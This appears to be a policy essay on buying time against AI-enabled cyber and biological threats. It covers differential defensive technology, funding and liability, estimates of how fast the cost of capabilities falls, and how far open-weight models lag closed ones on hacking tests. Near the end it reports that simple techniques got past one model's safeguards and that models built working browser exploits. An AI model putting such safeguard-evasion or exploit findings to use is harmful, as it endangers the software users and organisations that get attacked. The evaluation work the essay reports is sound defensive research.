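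The White House reportedly stalled Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to a wider range of firms, according to an article in Lawfare. Such a delay can work against the purpose of a buffer, because firms without access cannot use the model to check their own systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run.

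The federal government did less about resilience. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor could not point to any concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Members of Congress had only sent a letter urging the government to coordinate better on cyber risks. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action on AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies no longer believe that governments can keep these capabilities from malicious users. He wants policy to shift to securing government and private systems, which he expects to be "a heavy lift."

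Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for this pattern is that a president can restrict a company with a single decision, whereas resilience needs legislators to fund it, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organizations to change what they do. They think the American government has become poor at this kind of work. That is also the most serious practical objection to their position, because it depends on governments doing what they do least well. They reply that better policymaking would help with every future technology.

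Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards may delay misuse, but they do not produce vaccines or protective equipment. By October 2026, a year and a half had passed since Toner judged that the buffer for known pathogens had begun. She agreed with her interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution that the lack of action after the last pandemic did not bode well.

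### A buffer spent on nothing

In the earlier example of a 12-month buffer and an 18-month defense, starting work on the day of recognition left society exposed for 6 months. If officials instead spend the whole buffer deciding what to do, work begins only when small actors already have access, and the exposure lasts 18 months. If a government extends the buffer by 6 months by delaying release, but officials also start work 6 months later, the exposure still lasts 18 months. It begins 6 months later, and legitimate users lose 6 months of access.

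Delay is therefore worth much more if it comes with a commitment to use the time to prepare defenses. A government could tie a restriction to a funded program run by a named agency, and review both together. Toner does not propose such a link, but her strategy depends on something like it.

The short lag in hacking also changes the relative value of her two ways to lengthen the buffer. A few months are enough to repair some widely used software, but not to retrain thousands of infrastructure operators. Slower work will have to get most of its time from earlier forecasts, or from governments being willing to build defenses before anyone can say which model will make them necessary.

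## The case for building defensive technology first

A third group wants to start even earlier, by influencing which technologies people invent first. Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. If researchers have already invented a defense by the time forecasters recognize a dangerous capability, society only has to produce and adopt it, so D is much shorter.

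### From Bostrom to risk-sensitive innovation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that bans could hold, because somebody will probably develop any technology that promises large profits and needs neither rare materials nor big factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the weapon copies itself. Bostrom therefore wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that the protective ones arrive first. For advanced nanotechnology, he wanted defenses in use before many independent powers could build the weapons. This amounts to asking whether D is shorter than B.

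Nielsen (2024) argues in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition also seems to have stopped or delayed some nuclear technologies without a direct ban, by making them expensive to develop.

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into a policy proposal, *Differential technology development* (2022). In their announcement, they called it the first academic article, to their knowledge, to set out the principle comprehensively. They modeled it on climate policy, where governments reduce harm by speeding up low-emission energy. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach and presents it as something for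 research funders and regulators to consider when they look at a set of technologies together.

They identify three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter partly based on the same work, gives examples of each:

- A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. Permissive action links, for instance, are locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization.
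- A defensive technology leaves the risky technology as it is and reduces the harm it does, as seat belts do in cars.
- A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

The nuclear locks also show why order matters. The American military resented them, so installation lagged for years after the government required them, and the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features added late are often ineffective. The problem is worse for open-weight AI, because users can remove even the safeguards that developers built in from the start. Defensive technologies and substitutes are therefore more dependable than safety technologies against small actors who download their models.

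### When planners can change the order

The approach depends on people being able to anticipate what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

People have a poor record of predicting which technologies will be dangerous. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to design surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used a translation in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves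 in small steps, or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. The danger Toner warns about, from known pathogens, meets the condition of small steps, since researchers could measure each new model's ability to help a novice.

Delaying the danger and speeding up the defense are two ways to change the timing. Sandbrink and colleagues write, in a preprint passage quoted in the forum commentary *Thinking Out Loud*, that delay may be difficult unless one developer, or a few that coordinate, lead the field. Sandberg's history of bans supports this. Restrictions tend to hold when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when hardly anyone wants it, as with human reproductive cloning. They tend to fail when many people want something they can make cheaply and in secret, such as recreational drugs. An AI capability starts out closer to the technologies that are easy to restrict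 and moves toward those that are hard to restrict as its cost falls.

Efforts to speed up a technology have a better record. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled. If this continues, ten doublings would cut the price to about 11 percent of its starting level (0.8^10). Sandberg credits persistent investment while solar power could not yet compete. He considers the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program bad guides because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He expects extra money to achieve most in neglected fields and where engineers can improve an existing technology. Defenses that need entirely new tools may come too late.

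Building a defense also takes less agreement than delaying a danger, because one funder can be enough to produce a vaccine, while one developer can undo a delay. Suppose 20 funders each independently have a 10 percent chance of backing a useful project. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. The same arithmetic makes it dangerous for many groups to have access to a weapon. Needing only one funder helps with inventing a defense but not with deploying it, because one hospital that adopts it does not protect the others.

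Encryption is a current example. Sandberg expects quantum computers, once fully developed, to break nearly all of today's encryption. The US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to put resistant systems in place before then. The threat is clear well in advance, the new systems improve on an existing technology, and they act directly on the problem. Few dangers from AI meet all three conditions as clearly.

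### Defense without a central authority

The best-known version of the idea is "My techno-optimism", an essay that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published in late 2023 in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin agreed that most technology has made life better and that delaying it does harm, but he disagreed that everything should go faster. He proposed choosing technologies that make defense easier. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him the following year, noted that both enthusiasts for faster AI and people who feared it had praised the essay.

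Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, defines the approach as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration." He applies it in four domains.

| Domain | What people need protection from | Technologies he favors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Losing power, communications or supplies | Solar panels and batteries, satellite internet |
| Biological | Pandemics, natural or deliberate | Early detection, cleaner indoor air, vaccines with openly published designs |
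| Cyber | Attacks on computers | Mathematical proofs that software works as specified, and sandboxes that isolate programs from the rest of a computer |
| Information | Fraud and manipulation | Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write and rate corrections, and prediction markets |

The word "decentralized" excludes some technologies that would otherwise count as defensive. Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge." In his imagined pandemic of 2042, people carry pocket air testers and share the readings using cryptography that hides who sent them. A government could also track an outbreak by making everyone wear a monitoring device, but Buterin rejects that because central authority is often a source of risk. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously,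 because it would make rules easier to enforce.

Buterin also prefers defense for a political reason. Where attack is easy, he expects people to live under constant threat until someone strong enough to protect them takes power and keeps it. Easy defense reduces the need for a protector, so democratic or loosely organized societies can survive. His examples are Switzerland, which its mountains helped protect, and Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose people long lived largely outside state control.

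Easy defense does not always favor freedom. Medieval castles helped lords dominate the people around them, which is why Buterin explicitly excludes that kind of defense from his model. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, an essay on an online forum, gives a modern example. Making AI systems harder to trick is a standard defensive goal, but it could also make a dictator's monitoring systems harder for his subjects to evade. Buterin's argument therefore works only for defenses that ordinary people can afford and control, a condition that a cheap air filter meets much more clearly than a national monitoring network.

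### When there is no time to build

The criticism of his 2023 essay that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said there would be time to build all these defenses if powerful AI were 50 years away, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the defenses won't be ready, so someone also has to slow the dangerous technology down.

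The criticism repeats the problem of D and B. It is strongest where the defense has to pass through slow institutions, and weaker for software that developers can update quickly. It has nothing to do with whether defensive technology eventually works.

Buterin conceded in January 2025 that his first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. If the risk were high and powerful AI only about five years away, he would first support legal liability. If that proved too weak, he would support the ability to temporarily cut the world's supply of computing power. Both measures are meant to buy time for defensive technology. He called them "only temporary stopgaps", because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

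This brings Buterin close to Toner, but they differ over what to prepare. Her examples rely heavily on governments, whereas he wants tools that people can use whether or not their government is competent or trustworthy. He also estimates that a capability takes five years to move from a large cluster to a laptop, while Toner estimates a "couple of years." If she is right, a stopgap introduced at the last moment would provide less than half the time he expects.

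### How a defensive technology can go wrong

Many defensive tools also help attackers. Automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a network to find its weaknesses, can help owners repair them and intruders exploit them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends that developers assess both uses when they design a scheme that gives defenders better access to AI than others have. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was such a scheme. Bostrom treats a tool that helps both sides equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country has it first.

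This reply creates a problem for Buterin. If a tool protects people only when defenders get it first, somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and he wants to avoid relying on that kind of authority. He can avoid this problem by favoring tools that are of little use to an attacker, such as air filters, backup power or proofs that software is correct, but that leaves out some of the most useful tools in cybersecurity.

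Planners may also misjudge which technologies protect people. Nielsen's examples include Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. It looked purely defensive, but many analysts thought a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. Even vaccines can help an aggressor who immunizes his own side and then spreads the disease. Bostrom himself recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help defend against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people today would say work on superintelligence reduces risk, though he is gradually coming to think that using superintelligence for defense may be essential.

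Nielsen has no full answer to the question of which technologies count as defensive. He wants independent evaluators with different views to reassess each line of work regularly, and he suggests that prediction markets and closer study of past technologies could help. He also accepts that the classification is often reasonably clear for technologies that already exist, such as flame-retardant building materials. Sandberg expects judgments to be most reliable when a technology acts directly on the problem. Most of Nielsen's hard cases involve rivalry between states or technologies whose long-run effects are uncertain. A hospital that wants to keep its ventilators running during a cyberattack faces much less doubt about what counts as defensive.

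Protection may also encourage people to take more risks. *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests that a country with better bunkers might start more wars, or that its enemies might attack before the bunkers are finished. The forum commentary *Thinking Out Loud* compares this to large cars, which protect their occupants but shift some of the danger onto people in smaller ones. One proposed remedy is to design defenses that stop working if their owner starts an illegitimate war. The essay acknowledges that this would be extremely difficult, since few organizations would accept equipment that could fail them. Spreading protection widely is more practical, because then nobody gains much advantage over anyone else.

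This objection is weaker when the defenses are against small actors. Backup power doesn't make a hospital more likely to attack anyone. The greater risk is that AI developers and governments could treat a partly finished defense as permission to release a more dangerous model.

A more basic objection is that a society needs adequate defenses against every kind of attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, gives this reason for pessimism. Retaliation does not deter terrorists, so society needs a defense against each offensive technology they can obtain. If defenses in each of Buterin's four domains independently had a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the chance that all four were adequate would be about 66 percent.

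But the agenda also accepts that defensive technology might avoid some of the risks, and Sandberg claims only that the approach looks feasible in some domains. A defense against one kind of attack is still worth having when another kind remains possible. Given the objection, though, someone who expects a single failure to cause catastrophe would also want to limit access.

### Who pays for defense

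Markets tend to underfund defenses because many of them are public goods, which benefit people who have not paid for them. A company that stops an outbreak early, for example, also protects people who aren't its customers. Bostrom called reducing existential risk a global public good and wanted countries to share its cost. Buterin adds that decentralized defenses are even harder to fund. A company can charge for something it controls, but he wants designs that anyone can copy and systems that nobody controls.

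Public funding mostly helps people invent defenses, while liability gives people a reason to install the defenses that already exist.

#### Liability

Under liability rules, people harmed by an AI system could sue those responsible. Buterin prefers this to rules based on the cost of training a model. California's proposed SB-1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards DeepSeek reported training a very capable model for about $6 million. Liability doesn't depend on such a threshold, so developers can't avoid it just by training models more cheaply.

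Buterin would first make users liable, because they decide what an AI does. A user may be anonymous or too poor to pay for a disaster, but he argues that the average customer is neither, so developers would still want to sell products that don't expose customers to lawsuits. Because he accepts that someone with money has to be responsible, he would also extend liability to the companies that develop models or offer them as a service.

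His more unusual proposal is to make owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company that ran poorly protected servers could then have to pay for what an attacker did with them. This would give a very large number of organizations a reason to improve their security, regardless of which model attackers used. It would also be a heavy burden for hospitals and small utilities, which are often vulnerable because they lack money. Unless they had affordable insurance or help paying for upgrades, the rule would take money from them without making them safer.

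Liability has other limits. Buterin acknowledges that it won't restrain militaries, and that too much of it would discourage small innovators. Liability also doesn't deter a terrorist who expects to die or disappear. Even a large company could not pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less incentive to prevent one than the harm warrants.

#### Public funding

Governments can pay for defenses directly, but Buterin worries that officials will favor insiders or plan for past threats. He has promoted methods that spread the decision among many people. One is quadratic funding, in which a matching fund tops up private donations so that a project's total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the individual gifts. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × √1)^2, or $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives (√100)^2, or $100. The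 formula favors projects with many donors, on the assumption that something many people value is more likely to be a public good.

Buterin accepts that the method became a popularity contest. Project leaders spent much of their effort campaigning, and unglamorous work that others depended on got nothing. Many defenses are that sort of work. Relying on a small panel of experts instead reduces the campaigning but gives more influence to projects whose leaders know the panel.

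Buterin's latest proposal, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions because people are bad at judging total value. In one well-known study, people offered roughly $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them. In deep funding, a juror compares two projects and estimates how much more one contributed to a particular result. Each juror makes only a small random sample of the possible comparisons. Competing AI models fill in the rest, and the system combines them according to how well they match the jurors' answers. Buterin designed it with open-source software in mind, where it is fairly easy to see which project relies on which. But nobody can observe in the same way how much a stockpile helped prevent an attack that never happened.

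#### What the money has produced

Investors have put some money into the field. In 2024 the startup incubator Entrepreneur First, inspired by Buterin's essay, opened a program for companies building defensive technology. According to 80,000 Hours, it paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company, then helped them raise money for another 12 weeks. This kind of funding suits products with paying customers, such as security software, better than pandemic preparations that nobody will buy until there is a pandemic.

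By January 2025 Buterin could cite progress on openly published vaccines, more interest in indoor air quality, and growing use of cryptographic proofs in government identity systems. He also said several recipients of grants from Balvi, a philanthropic fund he set up, were building successful businesses on open designs. But in most of the areas he cares about, the leading projects were still proprietary. He gave no budgets for the projects he cited and did not estimate how much any of them reduces the risk of an attack.

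Larger sums have to come from governments. Buterin estimated in 2024 that many basic protections against disease would cost perhaps $5 billion of public money at most and require no coercion, and he complained that they were not happening.

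## How fast the cost of a given dangerous capability falls

Buterin thinks a capability takes about five years to move from a supercomputer to a laptop, and Toner thinks it takes about two. Which of them is closer depends on how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. Published estimates of the yearly fall in training compute run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, which is wide enough to support either view. But a small actor may not need to train anything if another developer publishes a model that already has the capability. In that case, the timing depends on how long published models take to catch up with private ones and how much they cost to run.

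### Estimates of catch-up progress

Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Progress at the frontier is how much more a leading developer can get out of the same compute. Catch-up can be faster because latecomers can train on a stronger model's outputs and know from the start that the capability is achievable.

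The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They counted only improvements in pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Leading developers now rely heavily on post-training, so the estimate is less useful for forecasting than for describing that period.

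In December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI published a new estimate of about sixfold a year, with a very wide range. The estimate depends on how much capability rises when a developer uses more compute, which they worked out from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series.

Later that month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, published a much higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from post-training. It forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

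A later review in Epoch AI's newsletter lists estimates for pre-training with error bars that together span 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Including post-training, the reviewer's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### How MIRI reached its figure

The method has four steps.

1. The author took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database, keeping only those that Epoch rated "confident" or "likely". Scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests.
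2. The author set a threshold at every fifth point on the index, from 5 to 65.
3. For each threshold, the author went through the models that had reached it in order of release, and kept each one that had used less training compute than any before it.
4. The author drew a straight line through the models that remained, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that threshold.

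For example, 31 models had scored at least 30. Five of them set successive records for the least compute between December 2024 and September 2025. Based on the line through those five, the compute needed to reach that score fell about 17-fold a year (1.22 orders of magnitude).

The rate of decline varies widely by threshold: the compute needed fell 2-fold a year at a score of 50 and almost 30,000-fold a year at 45. To combine the thresholds, the author weighted them by personal judgment, giving no weight to scores of 50 and above, where no more than two models had set records. The weighted average slope is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57-fold. The median slope is 1.21, or 16-fold.

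The higher figure depends heavily on one threshold. Leaving out the score of 45 and keeping the same weights lowers it to about 25-fold a year, and leaving out the next-fastest threshold as well lowers it to 17-fold. The median is therefore a better summary of these data than the 60-fold figure in the title.

The author checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the same tests with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall about 47-fold in a year. But this is a single pair from one developer, and the author chose the models partly because both were unusually efficient when they came out.

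### Objections to the method

Critics suspected that the result depended on a few models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute, such as xAI's Grok 3. If the first model to reach a threshold used far more compute than it needed, the next one makes progress look faster than it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the compute, by the available estimates, but algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. Repeating the analysis without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model lowered the weighted figure from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

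The compute figures are less certain because companies often do not disclose them and Epoch has to estimate them from other information. The method keeps the model with the lowest figure at each step, so one underestimate can distort the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold a year because of errors in the data for a couple of models, which the author found and corrected. Using only the estimates that Epoch rated "confident" gives a weighted figure of 47-fold a year and a median of 13-fold.

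Benchmark gaming could also make progress look faster than it is. Developers can train models to do well on popular tests, and test questions can end up in the training data. Both problems are probably worse for newer models, and the author accepts this as an important limitation. The index also includes tasks in which a model uses software tools, and two years earlier hardly any developer trained models for such tasks. The reviewer at Epoch AI thinks gaming should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models carry some of what they learn over to new tasks.

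Newer models also reach their scores partly by working longer on each question, which shifts some of the cost from training to use. One view is that this matters little for dangerous capabilities, because most tasks cost little in absolute terms. One study found that AI models could develop exploits (working attacks on software flaws) for about $24 each. A critic replied that running costs do matter for most of the work people currently pay AI to do.

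The same critic called the method unreliable but agreed that threefold a year is too low. The critic and MIRI's author then made checkable forecasts about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released in September 2025 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's author expected that a developer could match its score a year later with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic expected about a thirteenth. The critic added that such forecasts tend to overstate real catch-up because they rely on test scores.

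### Where the savings come from

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet their designs are not very different. The reviewer at Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms alone could produce such a gain and offers two other explanations.

One reason the cost of a given capability falls is better training data, including text that a stronger model writes for a weaker one to learn from. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it copied and used 3 percent of the training compute. Later developers can save this much compute only if they have access to a stronger model's outputs.

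The other explanation is that some improvements help more in larger training runs. Researchers found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design called the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work this way, they help a company with a large budget more than a small group, and the cost of a capability might fall more slowly as it approaches what an individual can afford. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

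### How long until a small group could retrain a model

If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time for a training run to fall from a cost of *C* to a cost of *c* is

*t* = ln(*C*/*c*) / ln(*r*)

The table applies this to a training run whose cost falls a thousandfold, from $100 million to $100,000. The last column also assumes that chip price performance keeps doubling every two years.

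| Yearly fall in compute | Basis | Years, if chip prices stay the same | Years, if chips also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | Epoch researchers, December 2025 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold | Reviewer at Epoch AI | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 20-fold | Expectation of the author at MIRI | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | Top of the main range from MIRI | 1.7 | 1.6 |

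The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. Under the MIRI author's 80 percent interval, the same fall could take anywhere from 16 months to 10 years. If moving from a supercomputer to a laptop is also roughly a thousandfold drop, Buterin's figure of five years implies a yearly fall of about 4-fold, and Toner's figure of two years implies about 32-fold. Most of the recent estimates lie between those two rates.

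These calculations cover only the computing cost of the final training run. A group that trains its own model must also pay for failed attempts, training data and skilled engineers, and those costs may fall more slowly. The decline still matters for governments because it keeps lowering the level at which they would have to cap compute.

### Downloading instead of retraining

The figures above overstate the barrier to a small actor. Suppose a company spends $100 million to train a model with a dangerous capability. Seven months later, training another model to match it would still cost about $9 million if compute needs fall 60-fold a year, and about $53 million if they fall 3-fold. Seven months is the upper end of the lag that AISI measured on hacking in July 2026. Hardly any criminal group could pay that much for training, but a second company could, and if it publishes the weights, nobody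 else has to pay for training.

Faster catch-up progress therefore mainly increases the number of companies that can match the leader. Small actors need only one of those companies to publish its model. Having more such companies makes publication more likely, but publication also depends on whether companies choose to publish and whether governments let them.

Running a published model costs far less than training one. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on the Firefox browser with about $1,000 of compute. Even if training costs fell 60-fold every year, the cost of a $100 million training run would take almost three years to fall to $1,000.

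### What it costs to run a model

Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to MIRI, the price per token of a model with a given score fell by a median of 37-fold a year and a weighted average of 82-fold.

The cost of completing a task has fallen more slowly than the price per token, because newer models write far more tokens before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for these extra tokens and found the five- to tenfold yearly fall described earlier. When they looked only at open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that efficiency improved about threefold a year.

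The two Qwen models show how large the difference can be. The newer one reached the same capability with an eleventh of the training compute, but it cost about 11 times as much to use. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the tests in the index, against 8.5 million for the older one, and running all the tests cost about $38 instead of $3.40.

AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came out four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later, cost 28 cents. AISI used developers' advertised prices, so the differences partly reflect how companies choose to price their models.

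The cheaper model was often worse at harder work. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of WIRED's reporting, describes tests that Vals, a company that evaluates AI, ran on two simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81 percent at $17 to $46. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27.

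These savings hardly matter for a single attack, because a criminal who can pay 28 cents can usually pay $12.50. They matter more to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets, since a thousand tasks would cost $12,500 at Opus 4.5's price and $280 at V4-Pro's. Falling running costs therefore increase the number of attempts, while releasing a more capable open model makes new attacks possible.

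### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags by comparing it with earlier closed models. If an open model released in June scores the same as a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

Open models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The gap in scores was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch measured an average lag of three months in October 2025, so the lag has grown slightly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimates a lag of four to eight months from outside data and finds that the lag shrank over two years. These measurements do not show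 a clear trend since late 2025.

For hacking, the lag has shortened. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 put it at six to ten months, and its tests of GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, put it at four to seven. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge and the hardest to someone with more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on them as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

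AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, not because it can't carry out the next step. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks the longer lag on networks fits a pattern in which open models look strong but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the test results are consistent with his view.

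There is much less evidence for biology. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. That lag is short compared with the years it takes to build many of the defenses against biological threats.

### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

AISI warned that it could not tell from its figures whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In the following months, evaluators tested two strong open models against that level of ability.

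The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. AISI tested it together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code and measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw to taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). GLM-5.2 had scored 24 percent, and the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

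On The Last Ones, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the most reliable closed models did so in six or seven of ten. Mythos Preview was the first model of any kind to complete the attack, in April, about three months before Kimi K3.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Those outputs would contain little about advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. The accusation is unproven, but the mechanism is plausible. If this explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model can slow the spread of a dangerous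 skill even when they don't slow the spread of general ability.

GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it in August. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic published its own tests at the end of September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived." In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

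Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be chance. On a separate test that Anthropic built, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 percent of 100 tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both failed.

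Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But Lambert (2026), who defends open models and thinks people exaggerated the danger from Mythos Preview, also concludes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 has reached Mythos Preview's level. If that is right, the lag was a little under five months, which is how long the companies in Project Glasswing had to look for flaws in their software before attackers could download a similar model.

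The evidence from Epoch's index of hacking ability is less clear. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where closed models stood on that index six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The best-supported conclusion is that by December 2026 an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at turning known browser flaws into exploits, but may still have been behind it at hacking more broadly.

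By then the closed models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the two models' success on the hardened company network as a rapid advance since April. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on that network, so nobody had shown whether an open-weight model could break into it too. Even if none could, anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 would still have the capability that worried people in April.

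### From test scores to real attacks

The estimates of catch-up progress come from general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, which do not measure any particular dangerous ability. Kimi K3, for example, nearly matches the leading models on general tests but is well behind them on hacking. Forecasting a specific danger therefore requires tests of that danger, which have been run on far fewer models.

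Some hacking tests make models look more dangerous than they are. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route through it. When Kimi K3 completed it, UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already given it access to. The hardened network was more realistic, but Help Net Security lists several ways it differed from a real company's. It had no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' main password protections. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

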